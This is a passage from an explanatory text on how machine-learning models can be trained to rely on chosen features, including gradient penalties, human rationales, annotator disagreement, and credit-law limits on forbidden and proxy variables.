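| Infant eyesight, tuned for shape | 90% | 6 points | 60 points |

The ranking reverses, so the ordinary network becomes the most human-like of the four, and training with infant eyesight makes networks less human-like. Researchers who wanted to close the gap with people would try to weaken the preference for shape. If the labels mean "what people here would call this picture", many of the right answers change too, and the right answer for the cat with elephant skin is now usually "elephant".

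However, none of the networks has changed, so each gives the same answers as before and is just as accurate in fog. A photograph of a real cat still shows a cat. Surgical ink is still useless for lesions that no doctor has marked, and the customs officer still needs to find elephant leather. The networks also still differ from children in Bern, though nobody would now describe that as a difference from people in general.

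The thought experiment doesn't settle whether people recognise distorted pictures well because they go by shape. Researchers could test this by showing the composites and some distorted photographs to people who apply a new name to things made of the same material. If these people classified the composites by texture but recognised objects through noise and blur as well as anyone else, human robustness would probably not depend on a preference for shape. If they did noticeably worse, that would be some evidence in favour of the preference, beyond the fact that humans have it.

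## Training a model to use chosen features

Once people have decided which feature a model should use, they still have to get the model to use it, and the standard loss doesn't help with that. They can change the training pictures, as researchers did when they repainted ImageNet, or change the loss so that it also depends on which parts of the input the model responds to.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) took the second approach in *Right for the Right Reasons*. A person marks the parts of an input that should not affect the answer, and training penalises the model for being sensitive to them. They call a model right for the right reasons if its rules generalise well and agree with what experts know about the problem.

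One of their examples shows why an expert might want to intervene. A model trained on hospital records had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely than others to be readmitted. That was true in the records, but only because those patients had received better care. Using the model to decide who needed care most would have put patients with asthma in danger.

### How the penalty works

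The marks form a mask $A$. If the person judges input $d$ of picture $n$ (a pixel, for example) to be irrelevant, $A_{nd}$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. Training minimises

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\ln \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{right answers}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_1\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Big(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\ln\hat{y}_{nk}\Big)^2}_{\text{right reasons}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2}_{\text{small weights}}.$$

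The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, summed over all pictures $n$ and categories $k$. $y_{nk}$ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others, and $\hat{y}_{nk}$ is the probability the model gives that category. The last term adds up the squares of the model's weights $\theta_i$. It keeps the weights small, a common precaution against fitting chance patterns in the training data.

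The middle term is new. The derivative, or gradient, measures how much the model's log-probabilities would change if pixel $x_{nd}$ became slightly brighter. Squaring it makes increases and decreases count alike. Where $A_{nd}$ is 0, the term vanishes, so the model can respond strongly to unmarked pixels without penalty. The constant $\lambda_1$ sets how much the reasons count compared with the answers.

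Ross and colleagues considered rewarding sensitivity to the relevant pixels instead, but nobody knows in advance how large that sensitivity should be. In many models, it should be small when the model's confidence in its answer is already high. They also decided against deleting the marked pixels, because people's marks can be imprecise.

### Grey squares on handwritten digits

They tested the method on MNIST, a standard collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. To each picture they added a misleading cue, a grey square 4 pixels wide in a random corner. In the training pictures the square's brightness was $255 - 25y$ for the digit $y$, so a 0 had a white square and a 9 had a nearly black one. In the test pictures the brightness was random.

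On ordinary MNIST, their small network was right on 98% of the training pictures and 96% of the test ones. With the grey squares, it was right on 99.6% of the training pictures but only 55% of the test ones. When they trained it again with a mask over the squares, its test accuracy returned to the level for ordinary MNIST.

Developers normally choose a constant like $\lambda_1$ by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on held-out pictures. This fails if the held-out pictures contain the same misleading squares, because the best value would then be the one that lets the network use them. Ross and colleagues recommend a value that makes the first two terms about equal in size, which was 1,000 in most of their experiments.

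### Two cues and two weights

A model with only two weights is enough to show how the penalty chooses between rules that fit the data equally well. Let $s$ stand for an animal's shape and $t$ for its texture, each $+1$ for a cat and $-1$ for an elephant. The model computes a score, called a logit,

$$z = w_1 s + w_2 t,$$

and gives "cat" the probability $1/(1+e^{-z})$. In every training picture $s = t$, so the logit is $w_1 + w_2$ for cats and minus that for elephants. The cross-entropy loss therefore depends only on the sum of the weights and not on how the model divides it between them.

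Suppose the two weights sum to 4. The ordinary penalty on large weights favours an equal split, because $2^2 + 2^2 = 8$ while $4^2 + 0^2 = 16$. For a cat with elephant skin, $s = 1$ and $t = -1$, so equal weights give a logit of $2 - 2 = 0$ and a probability of 50%.

Suppose someone marks texture as irrelevant. The derivative of the logit with respect to $t$ is $w_2$, so the simplest version of the penalty is $\lambda_1 w_2^2$. If $\lambda_1$ is large, the way to keep the sum at 4 with the smallest penalty is to put all of it on shape. Marking shape as irrelevant instead would put all of it on texture.

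| Marked as irrelevant | $w_1$ (shape) | $w_2$ (texture) | Training accuracy | Logit for a cat with elephant skin | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2 | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Texture | 4 | 0 | 100% | 4 | 98% |
| Shape | 0 | 4 | 100% | −4 | 2% |

With a weaker penalty, the model uses both shape and texture. If the penalty on texture is only as strong as the ordinary one on large weights, the best weights are 8/3 for shape and 4/3 for texture, and the probability of "cat" is 79%.

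Ross and colleagues found the same behaviour in a real network. They made 5-by-5-pixel pictures that the network could sort perfectly by checking either whether the four corners were the same colour or whether three pixels in the top row were all different colours. With no pixels marked as irrelevant, the network learned the corner rule every time. When they marked the corners as irrelevant, it switched to the other rule, though it used both rules across a wide range of intermediate settings. They had to mark about 1,000 pictures, or 5% of the collection, to make it switch, but 50 were enough if every training step included some marked pictures.

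With the corners marked, the network needed more pictures to become accurate. But marking everything except the corners let it reach 95% accuracy with fewer than 100 pictures, compared with almost 10,000 without a mask. So a mask can greatly reduce the data a network needs if it points to a rule that is easy to learn, but can increase it if it excludes that rule.

Nothing in the loss checks whether the mask is sensible. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) says that what the right reasons are "depends entirely on the practitioner deploying the model". Its method, CDEP, compares a feature's contribution to the output with a target the user sets. The target is usually zero, but users can also choose one that makes the model rely more on a feature.

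They did this with race, in data used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. An ordinary model wrongly recommended jail for 47% of the Black defendants who did not go on to reoffend and 22% of the white ones. Hiding race from the model changed these figures only to 44% and 23%. Training the model to give race more importance changed them to 39% and 20%, with about the same overall accuracy. Giving race more importance therefore narrowed the gap more than hiding it did, though the differences are modest for five runs. Someone who objects on principle to using race could have used the same method to make the model give it less importance.

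### Letting a person choose between models

When nobody knows in advance which pixels to mark as irrelevant, Ross and colleagues propose training a series of models. The first has no mask. The program then finds the pixels to which that model is most sensitive, marks them as irrelevant and trains a second model, which has to find another way to get the answers right. It adds the second model's pixels to the mask, trains a third, and continues until accuracy falls or the explanations stop changing. An expert then looks at what each model uses and chooses a model.

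With the 5 by 5 pictures, the first two models learned the two rules and the third did no better than guessing, as expected if there are only two rules. With the grey squares, the second model already matched the accuracy for ordinary MNIST, although nobody had told the program about the squares. By the last round, some models had gone back to using the squares.

This variant handles underspecification more openly than ordinary training, which produces one model without showing that other rules fit the data too. Someone still has to judge between the models, because all of them can be accurate on the training data. The variant also works only if different rules depend on different pixels. A model that identifies cats by their shape and one that identifies them by their fur may be sensitive to mostly the same pixels.

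### Shape and texture occupy the same pixels

The two-weight model has a separate input for each cue, but in a photograph shape and texture can occupy the same pixels. A mask marks regions of the image, so it can't exclude the texture in a region and keep the shape. The shop that wants to file a cat-shaped purse under "cat" even though it is made of elephant leather would have this problem. To make a model ignore the leather, the shop would have to mark the whole surface of the purse, and the model could then no longer use the contours there. Marking only the interior would keep the outline but still remove the eyes and the folds of the ears.

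Rieger and colleagues measured how much this matters by comparing the grey squares with coloured digits. In the coloured version, each digit has its own colour in training, and the colours are inverted in the test pictures. The table shows test accuracy; guessing would give 10%.

| Training | Grey squares in the corners | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.1% | 0.2% |
| Gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues | 99.0% | 0.2% |
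| Expected gradients, a later variant | 97.8% | 10.0% |
| CDEP | 97.2% | 31.0% |

The gradient penalty was the best method for the squares but did not help with the colours. Expected gradients reached 10% only by making the network give the same answer every time.

CDEP did better because it penalised the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape, and left the network free to use combinations of them. Even so, 31% is a poor result for a problem that, as Rieger and colleagues point out, disappears if the digits are converted to grey. They suggest that the same penalty discourages reliance on texture, but a texture such as stripes is also a combination of pixels, so the network would be as free to use the stripes as the outline.

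Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2020), in *Right for the Right Concept*, found the same limit in pictures of scenes with several objects. One class always contained a large cube and a large cylinder. The cube was always grey in the training pictures but could be any colour in the test pictures. Another class had a similar flaw involving material. A standard convolutional network was right on 99.6% of held-out pictures with the misleading cues but only 70.3% of the test pictures. The researchers then trained the network so that its heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that matter most to its answer, matched the relevant objects. Test accuracy rose only to 70.8%. The heat maps now highlighted the right cube, but they couldn't show whether the network was using its shape or its colour.

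### Naming the feature

Stammer and colleagues solved the problem with a second model that first turns each picture into a table listing every object's size, shape, material and colour, and then classifies the table. Shape and colour are now separate entries, so a person can mark one and leave the other. This model was right on 81.7% of the test pictures without feedback and 91.3% after the researchers gave it the correct class rules. A single instruction never to use the colour grey raised accuracy on the class with the grey cube from 53.0% to 83.5%.

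This is close to a real version of the two-weight model, and it works for the same reason. But the researchers trained the first stage on scenes with labelled attributes, so someone had already decided that shape, colour and material were worth listing. Listing attributes is easy for computer-drawn cubes and much harder for cats, whose fur and contours nobody has catalogued in this way.

Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, name a feature without such a table. They collect some pictures that contain the feature and some that don't, and compare the network's internal activity on the two sets. The difference gives a direction $h$ in the space of possible activity. If $a$ is the activity for a picture and $f(a)$ the output computed from it, they fine-tune the network with the penalty

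$$\big(\nabla_a f(a) \cdot h\big)^2,$$

which is large if moving the activity slightly in the direction $h$ changes the output. This is the same idea as the original penalty, but with a concept in place of a pixel. A person has to say only whether a picture contains the feature, and not where. That makes it possible to penalise features with no particular location, such as the overall brightness of an X-ray. It can also apply to one class at a time, so that a network might ignore collars when judging whether hair is blond and still use them for something else.

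The method depends on finding the right direction. Dreyer and colleagues checked this by adding a known artefact to pictures and measuring how the network's activity changed. Directions found by their preferred method, a simple correlation, matched the average change with a similarity above 90%, while those from the usual classifiers stayed below 60%. *Concept Distillation* (2023) shows that a network can also merge two concepts, so that penalising one could damage the other. In a network trained on digits where every zero was red, the direction for "red" matched red zeros better than it matched plain examples of red. The paper proposes finding the direction in a separate teacher network, and its tests include digits with misleading textures as well as colours.

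A developer can also remove a direction from a finished network without retraining, as *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) does for colours in coloured digits. For object photographs, though, "texture" is probably more than one direction. Fur, bark and elephant skin have little in common beyond being surface patterns, so a developer might have to find and suppress a great many directions, some of which are useful for recognising shape.

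### Penalising activity or changing the pictures

In a deep network, a penalty on the input can miss what happens in deeper layers. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2024), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, added short strings of letters to the corners of chest X-rays, "ABC" for healthy patients and "XYZ" for those with pneumonia. They found that the strings could reappear in the activity of deeper layers under the gradient penalty, and one of the three networks they trained with it still relied on the strings.

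A convolutional layer keeps the layout of the picture, so their alternative shrinks the mask to the size of each layer and penalises any activity inside the marked area. With this penalty, all three networks did about as well on the chest X-rays as networks trained on clean pictures, and their accuracy hardly changed when the researchers swapped the strings. Training was also about three to four times as fast as with the gradient penalty, which needs derivatives of derivatives. But the method still needs a mask, and it suppresses everything inside the marked area, so it is even less suited to separating a cat's fur from its shape.

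Masks also take a lot of work to draw. Zhang and colleagues tried replacing them with marks made by another network, trained on a small clean collection. This worked well for the chest X-rays, even when the clean collection was only 1% of the data, but for knee X-rays it worked reasonably well with only one of the three networks.

Changing the training pictures, if a developer can do so, may be simpler than using any penalty. In a popular collection of skin lesion pictures, coloured plasters appear in about half the harmless cases and in none of the cancers. Rieger and colleagues compared several remedies by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random cancer a higher risk than a random harmless lesion. On test pictures without plasters, ordinary training scored 0.87, training with the CDEP penalty scored 0.89, and ordinary training after removing the plaster pictures scored 0.88. Removing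 those pictures worked almost as well as CDEP, perhaps because there were so many harmless cases. The gradient penalty scored only 0.75, though memory limits kept the researchers from tuning it properly.

An automatic rule created the masks for CDEP by marking areas whose colour differed strongly from a typical Caucasian skin tone. The rule found the plasters in that collection, but in images of patients with darker skin it might mark the skin itself.

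Changing the pictures can separate even cues that share pixels, as training on repainted photographs did for shape and texture, but this requires a way to change one cue and leave the other alone. Style transfer does this for texture, at least roughly. Nobody has an equally convenient tool for most of the features experts care about, such as the patterns dermatologists look for in a lesion.

### Whether human rationales help

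A rationale is the part of an input that a person marks as the reason for a label, such as the words "I hate" in a film review. In the experiments with grey squares, the researchers planted the misleading cue themselves. It is less obvious that ordinary rationales, which people give to explain their answers, make models better.

Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021), in *What to Learn, and How*, tested this on three datasets in which a model has to decide whether a statement about a passage is true. They used BERT, then a standard language model for such tasks. In the rationale versions, one copy of BERT picks out the important words, guided by human rationales, and a second copy gives the answer.

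| Accuracy | MultiRC (reading comprehension) | FEVER (fact checking) | e-SNLI (short inferences) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT without rationales | 68.1% | 90.2% | 89.7% |
| Plain training on rationales | 67.0% | 90.7% | 87.8% |
| Best version | 71.2% | 91.5% | 90.1% |

Plain training on rationales made the model worse on two of the three collections. The best versions gained about 3, 1 and 0.4 percentage points, and the last gain was not statistically significant. Carton and colleagues chose them from 72 variants (36 for e-SNLI), so part of the gain may come from the search. All three best versions gave the second copy of BERT the whole text, with the important words tagged. This improved accuracy on two of the collections, but it gives much less assurance that the model relies on the tagged words.

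Some of the human rationales were inadequate. In one MultiRC passage, a girl called Mandy likes making pictures of flowers, and the model has to judge whether she likes making pictures of baseball. The rationale leaves out the words about flowers, so the marked words alone are not enough to answer the question. In general, leaving out useful words did much more damage than including useless ones. The researchers tried training only on rationales that were sufficient for the right answer, but this didn't help, possibly because it left less data.

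Even a real improvement may not come from the content of the rationales, because almost any extra penalty can keep a model from memorising its training data. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BERT, are you paying attention?* by comparing human rationales with the same number of randomly chosen words. They trained BERT and a later model, DeBERTa, to direct attention, the mechanism that weights some words more than others, towards one set or the other. The tasks were judging sentiment, detecting hate speech and identifying the writer's stance on a topic. Random words often improved accuracy about as much as human rationales did.

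Human rationales were more useful against a strong misleading cue. The researchers changed the punctuation in some of 500 film reviews so that positive reviews had exclamation marks and negative ones had question marks. They tested the models on reviews with the punctuation reversed, using the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. With a quarter of the training reviews altered, BERT scored 0.07 without rationales, 0.09 with random words and 0.27 with human rationales. DeBERTa scored 0.51, 0.52 and 0.73. These results are among the most favourable, and with a different form of the penalty, random words did slightly better than rationales for DeBERTa. BERT's score of 0.27 also means it still mostly followed the punctuation.

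*VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) reports a clearer benefit for questions about pictures. It combines four goals for the model: to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to be uncertain when given only unimportant regions, to be insensitive to unimportant regions, and to have explanations that resemble the human marks. The table gives accuracy on test sets where the relation between a question's wording and its answer differs from that in training.

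| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Answers, with random regions hidden | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| Gradient penalty alone | 37.5% | 32.0% | 28.7% |
| All four goals, real marks | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| All four goals, random marks | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

Random marks made the model worse than no marks at all, so the improvement came from the content of the marks. This result is stronger than those for text, and it counters earlier findings that random marks did as well as real ones. But the gradient penalty alone gave no clear benefit.

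The marks in the first two collections come from computer programs or scene descriptions, which identify the objects a question is about. Only in VQA-HAT did people show what they found important, by uncovering parts of a blurred picture. The gain over the best training without marks was smallest there, at about 2 points compared with nearly 5 for CLEVR-XAI. The collections differ in other ways too, but this result fits the evidence from text that people's own rationales are a noisier guide than a precise statement of what is relevant.

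The studies support a fairly narrow use of rationales. Rationales can reduce a model's reliance on a misleading cue, especially if the marks are accurate and the cue is strong, but they don't dependably raise ordinary accuracy.

### Explanations that look right

All these methods rely on some measurement of a model's reasons, such as a gradient, a heat map or attention. Training can improve the measurement without changing what the model relies on. For example, the network that learned to highlight the right cube still went by its colour. In the experiments on text, Herrewijnen and colleagues moved the models' attention towards the human rationales, but SHAP, a separate method that estimates how much each word contributes to an answer, gave explanations no closer to the rationales than before.

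The gradient penalty has a loophole of its own, because it measures only the effect of very small changes. Suppose that the model with two cues computes

$$z = 4 \cdot \text{clip}(2t),$$

where "clip" replaces anything above 1 with 1 and anything below $-1$ with $-1$. At $t = 1$ and $t = -1$ the function is flat, so the derivative is zero and so is the penalty. Yet the model uses nothing except texture, and changing $t$ from 1 to $-1$ takes the probability of "cat" from 98% to 2%. An ordinary network can easily compute such a function. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients describe a model only to a first approximation. Their network did not exploit the loophole with the grey squares, since its test accuracy recovered, but a low penalty alone would not have proved that.

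One reply is to require explanations to be faithful as well as similar to human ones. A faithful explanation reflects what the model actually uses. Researchers test this by removing the parts of the input marked as important and checking that the model becomes less confident. Ying and colleagues found across 4 million predictions that models whose explanations resembled human ones were more often correct only when those explanations were faithful. Among the most faithful explanations, a model was right about 90% of the time when its explanation agreed fully with the human one and about 12.5% of the time when it disagreed as much as possible. Among the least faithful, agreement made essentially no difference to accuracy.

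*REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023) trains a model to give reasons that are both faithful and human-like. The model selects a fraction of the words, and the loss rewards it for choosing words that are enough for the answer, that make the answer worse when removed, and that people also marked. On a relative scale where higher is better, training for human likeness alone scored 0.94 for likeness and 0.72 for faithfulness. Training for faithfulness alone scored 0.36 for likeness and 0.92 for faithfulness, and training for both scored 0.99 for likeness and 0.88 for faithfulness. The two goals are therefore compatible, at least for short texts, but training only for faithfulness does not produce human-like reasons.

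Good scores of this kind may still be of little help in predicting how a model will perform elsewhere. Ying and colleagues tried to predict their models' accuracy on the altered test sets. Ordinary accuracy on familiar data gave a correlation of 0.86, and adding their measures of right reasons gave 0.85. They still think the measures describe desirable behaviour, but they don't recommend them for predicting generalisation.

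Changing the cue itself is a more direct test than relying on explanations. Zhang and colleagues did this when they swapped the letters on the X-rays. A model that ignores the letters will give the same answers after the swap, whatever its heat maps look like. The test works only for cues that someone has thought of and knows how to change. The letters were easy to change because the researchers had added them.

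## Who chooses the features in practice

The letters on the X-rays were plainly the wrong feature, because researchers had added them to mislead the network. In an ordinary project, nobody deliberately adds a misleading feature, and several people decide which feature the model is meant to use, often while thinking about something else.

### From the label to the approval

Suppose a hospital wants a classifier that helps doctors find skin cancer in photographs. Its project team has to decide whether "cancer" means what a laboratory found in a tissue sample or what a dermatologist concluded from the photograph. If the labels come from the laboratory, any pattern that predicts the laboratory's findings will help the classifier, including one that no dermatologist has noticed. If they come from dermatologists, training rewards the classifier for copying their judgment, including their mistakes.

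Whoever collects the photographs determines which cues accompany the labels. Doctors at one clinic may draw ink around worrying lesions, while those at another put coloured plasters next to harmless ones. The collector probably doesn't think of this as choosing features. The benchmark's builders then choose the test pictures. If these come from the same clinics, a classifier that relies on ink will pass, but if they show lesions that no doctor has marked, it will fail. The makers of the cue-conflict test had a similar influence when they selected the source pictures and showed people silhouette icons.

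If the team trains the classifier with rationales, a dermatologist may outline the part of each picture that matters, or a programmer may write a rule to do it automatically. An engineer also picks an explanation method to show doctors what the classifier relied on, and this choice can change what they see. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) applies two common methods to language models and notes that their results are frequently uncorrelated. Finally, a regulator or hospital manager decides whether to approve the classifier. They can turn it down, but by then they can't easily change which features it uses.

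The table gives a rough idea of what published studies record about each decision. Companies' internal documents may be better or worse.

| Decision | Who usually makes it | Usually written down | Usually left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Project team | The list of labels | Why the team chose them |
| Pictures | Whoever has access to a source | Sources and numbers | Cues that happen to accompany a label |
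| Benchmark | Researchers, often at another institution | Test pictures and scoring | Which new conditions the test stands for |
| Rationales | Paid annotators, or a programmer's rule | Instructions and number of annotators | Who the annotators were and where they disagreed |
| Explanation method | Engineer | Name of the method | What another method would have shown |
| Approval | Regulator or manager | The decision and the accuracy figures | Which features would have led to a refusal |

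Studies that do describe their annotators may put the description in an appendix, where few people look. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), a study of how explanations written by language models sway people's judgments of plausibility, lists its recruitment criteria there. The researchers recruited through Prolific, a website for finding paid participants, and accepted only people in the United States whose main language was English and who had at least an undergraduate degree. They recruited equal numbers of men and women to keep gender from biasing the results, but took no similar precaution for education, and the degree requirement excluded most American adults.

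### Whose reasons the models matched

Jakobsen and colleagues tested whether it matters who marks the rationales. They recruited six groups by combining three of Prolific's ethnic categories (Black/African American, Latino/Hispanic and White/Caucasian) with two age ranges (below 36 and above 37). Each person labelled about ten short texts and marked the words that supported their label. Annotators in most earlier collections only had to justify a correct label they were given, but these annotators chose their own because people are poor at explaining other people's choices.

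The texts came from three existing collections, and one person from each group judged every text.

| Collection | Task | Texts | People in each group | Texts to which all six groups gave the same label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaSent | Is a sentence from a customer review positive or negative? | 480 | 48 | 209 (44%) |
| SST-2 | Is a sentence from a film review positive or negative? | 263 | 26 | 152 (58%) |
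| CoS-E | Which answer to a common-sense question is best? | 500 | 50 | 161 (32%) |

The final data came from 744 people. In deciding whose answers to include, the researchers excluded another 185 people, mostly because the ethnicity they gave in the survey did not match their Prolific profile. For example, many people with a Latino profile described themselves as White. Jakobsen and colleagues point out that such answers are not necessarily errors, since people can identify with more than one group.

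To compare reasons fairly, the researchers used only the texts in the last column. They measured the overlap between two people's marks by

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R},$$

where $P$ is the share of the first person's marked words that the second also marked, and $R$ is the share of the second person's that the first also marked. One of the sentences was "We were helped by two awesome ladies." Suppose one person marks only "awesome" and another marks "helped", "awesome" and "ladies". Then $P = 1$, $R = 1/3$ and the overlap is 0.5, although both consider the sentence positive.

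People who agreed on a label often marked different words. Their marks overlapped most for the customer reviews and least for the common-sense questions. For instance, everyone might agree that people stand in a line outside at a bus depot, but one person may base that answer on "people standing" and another on "a line outside". White annotators' marks were on average the most similar to other groups' marks, and young Black annotators' were the least similar, especially for reviews.

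This is evidence that groups differ, but it doesn't show how large those differences are compared with differences between individuals. Each text had only one annotator from each group, so nobody can check whether two young Black annotators would agree with each other more than either would with an older White one.

The researchers then trained 16 language models on the same tasks, including several versions of BERT, and used the two explanation methods to find each model's most important words. From each text they took about as many words as people had marked, roughly 30%. For reviews, the models' words matched older annotators' choices better than younger annotators' in all three ethnic groups, except among White annotators of film reviews. For the common-sense questions, the match differed little between groups.

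The models did not match any group of people well. With one explanation method, the average overlap was 0.29, and the average gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups was 0.054. Marking 30% of the words at random would give an overlap of roughly 0.3 with people who also marked 30%. By this measure, the average model's reasons were no closer to people's than random words, so the gap is weak evidence of whose reasons the models share.

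Larger models generally predicted labels better, but in most comparisons their reasons overlapped less with people's, and the gap between groups did not shrink. A model that predicted a group's labels well did not necessarily match that group's reasons. Jakobsen and colleagues expect, but did not test, that models will be less robust for groups whose reasons they don't match. Ying and colleagues' results cast some doubt on this, because their measures of right reasons did not help predict accuracy on altered test sets. All 16 models are also much older and smaller than current ones.

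More recent work has language models write the reasons and asks people to check them. *PALMs* (2026) generates rationales for the preferences of people in five countries, based on theories of personality, culture and values. Two annotators each rated 600 rationales, covering ten preferences per country, for how well they applied the theory to the imagined person. The annotators' knowledge of the theories qualified them to judge whether a rationale applied a theory properly, but their ratings don't establish that people in the country would give that reason. This kind of checking could also hide disagreement. If explanations sway what people find plausible, as *Arguments that Alter Minds* reports, annotators who read the same explanation may agree more than they would have on their own.

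### Averaging disagreement or keeping it

Developers who collect conflicting rationales usually need to combine them into a single mask. Suppose that, for the model with one weight for shape and one for texture, six of ten annotators mark texture as irrelevant and four mark shape, and the weights still have to sum to 4.

With a majority vote, only texture gets a penalty, so the model again puts 98% on "cat" for the cat with elephant skin. If the developers average the marks instead, the penalty is proportional to

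$$0.4\,w_1^2 + 0.6\,w_2^2,$$

which is smallest at $w_1 = 2.4$ for shape and $w_2 = 1.6$ for texture. The logit is then 0.8 and the probability of "cat" is 69%. Every annotator wanted the model to ignore one of the cues, and the averaged model uses both.

The developers could also preserve the disagreement by training one model on each set of marks and reporting that six in ten annotators favoured the model that classifies by shape. This would describe the annotators' views accurately, but the shop would still have to choose one shelf for the cat-shaped purse.

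Averaging works better if the annotators have the same rule in mind and differ only through carelessness, because their mistakes tend to cancel out. It works badly if they hold two considered views, since the result may be a rule nobody proposed. A majority vote at least gives a rule somebody wanted, but the majority depends on whom the developers recruited, and ten customs officers would probably have voted to ignore shape.

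Carelessness is often hard to tell from considered disagreement in advance, which is a good reason to store each person's marks separately. A developer can average the marks later but can't recover them from the average alone.

### Grounds for choosing

People can claim the right to settle such disagreements on several grounds. The table tests five of them on three systems.

| Ground | Skin-lesion classifier | Loan model | Object-naming system |
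|---|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | Strong: dermatologists can check their opinions against tissue samples | Partial: statisticians know what predicts repayment, which doesn't settle what is fair | Partial: a zoologist knows what a cat is, but not what people call a toy cat |
| Speaking the language | Very weak: usage doesn't determine which lesions are cancer | Weak: it helps only with wording the reasons | Strong: speakers settle what a word applies to |
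| Being affected | Strong on which mistakes are worse, weak on which patterns indicate cancer | Strong for objecting to a feature, weaker for choosing one | Weak, unless a label insults or excludes someone |
| Legal authority | Strong on what evidence a maker must provide | Strong: a legislature can forbid even a feature that predicts well | Weak: the law rarely deals with such names |
| Responsibility for the outcome | Strong: the doctor who signs the diagnosis has to be able to overrule the classifier | Partial: the lender pays for bad loans but not for wrong refusals | Depends on the use: the shop and the customs officer answer for different mistakes |

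Expert opinion carries the most weight when independent evidence can prove it wrong. A dermatologist who relies too much on a lesion's colour will eventually see laboratory results that contradict their diagnoses. Laboratory results can't show that judging an applicant by postcode is unfair, so a statistician's opinion on that question has no special standing.

Speakers know things about their own words that an outside expert can miss, as the psychologists found when their Tsimane' interpreters questioned the shape match.

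Loan applicants have a good claim to be heard because a lender that wrongly refuses someone never finds out that the person would have repaid. But each applicant also wants features that favour them, which is a reason to let applicants object to features rather than choose them. Responsibility has a similar weakness, since it gives a lender or doctor a motive to avoid bad features but also to prefer ones that are easy to defend afterwards.

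No single basis for choosing features is enough for all three systems. Dermatologists seem the right people to propose features for lesions, with laboratory tests as a check. Speakers should decide what an object-naming system calls things, at least until somebody gives the system a narrower purpose. Loans are the hardest case because the most predictive features may also be the most objectionable. Legislatures have made part of the choice for loans.

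### Features the law forbids

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbade lenders to discriminate by sex or marital status. Two years later Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and income from public assistance, among other grounds. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, applies the act through rules called Regulation B. The current text, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, provided that age doesn't count against elderly applicants. It rules out the other grounds: "Besides age, no other prohibited basis may be used as a variable." This holds however well the variable predicts repayment, so of the four standards for a bad feature, the rule is close to the harm standard and doesn't depend on generalisation.

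The European Union restricts the information that lenders may use in consumer credit checks. Under Directive (EU) 2023/2225, this information "shall not include" special categories of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and health. Lenders also may not use social networks as a source. The directive applies from 20 November 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Implemented Consumer Credit Directive including data protection measures*.

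Health is on the European list but not the American one, while sex and marital status are on the American list but not the European one. Other laws cover some of these omissions in both places. Still, a model that is lawful in one place may need different inputs in the other, even if the same features predict repayment in both.

### Features that stand in for a forbidden one

Removing a variable from a model doesn't remove the information it carried. Suppose a lender has records of 1,000 applicants from group A, 10% of whom failed to repay, and 1,000 from group B, 20% of whom failed to repay. Eighty percent of group A live in the north of the city, and 80% of group B live in the south. Within each group, people in the north and south are equally likely to repay.

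The law forbids the lender to use the group, so it uses the district. The failure rate is

$$\frac{800 \times 0.1 + 200 \times 0.2}{1000} = 12\%$$

in the north and 18% in the south. If the lender refuses everyone whose risk is above 15%, it refuses 20% of group A and 80% of group B. District predicts repayment here only because it indicates the group.

The lender could remove the district too, but many weak indicators together can still reveal an applicant's group. If 25 independent features each match the group 60% of the time, the majority of them will match it 85% of the time. Real features are rarely independent, which makes them less informative in combination, but a lender may have hundreds of them.

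American law used to deal with this problem partly through the "effects test", also called disparate impact. A lender could be liable for a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harmed a protected group, unless the practice had a legitimate justification. Regulation B had recognised the test since 1977, but the CFPB removed it in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and due to take effect 90 days later. Under the new rule, neutral criteria violate the regulation only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of a protected characteristic.

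The Supreme Court has accepted the effects test under employment and housing laws that refer to the effects of an action. The agency mainly argues that the credit act has no such wording. The Court has never ruled on whether the credit act allows the test. The agency also argues that liability for effects could push lenders to take race or sex into account to avoid lawsuits. Opponents replied that Congress intended the test, as committee reports from the 1970s indicate, and that complex AI models make it more necessary.

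A training program has no intentions, and it will use the district simply because that reduces the loss. Under the effects test, the 20% and 80% refusal rates would be enough to require the lender to justify using the district. Under the new rule, someone has to show what the lender's staff intended. It is less clear what follows if the staff measure the gap, understand its cause and keep the model anyway.

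The gap is hard to measure without information about applicants' groups. Some commenters on the rule asked the CFPB to clarify whether lenders may use statistical estimates of group membership to check their own compliance. A ban on using a characteristic can also rule out a remedy. When Rieger and colleagues trained a model that predicts reoffending to give race more importance, the gap in wrongful jail recommendations narrowed, but a lender that did the same would be using a forbidden variable.

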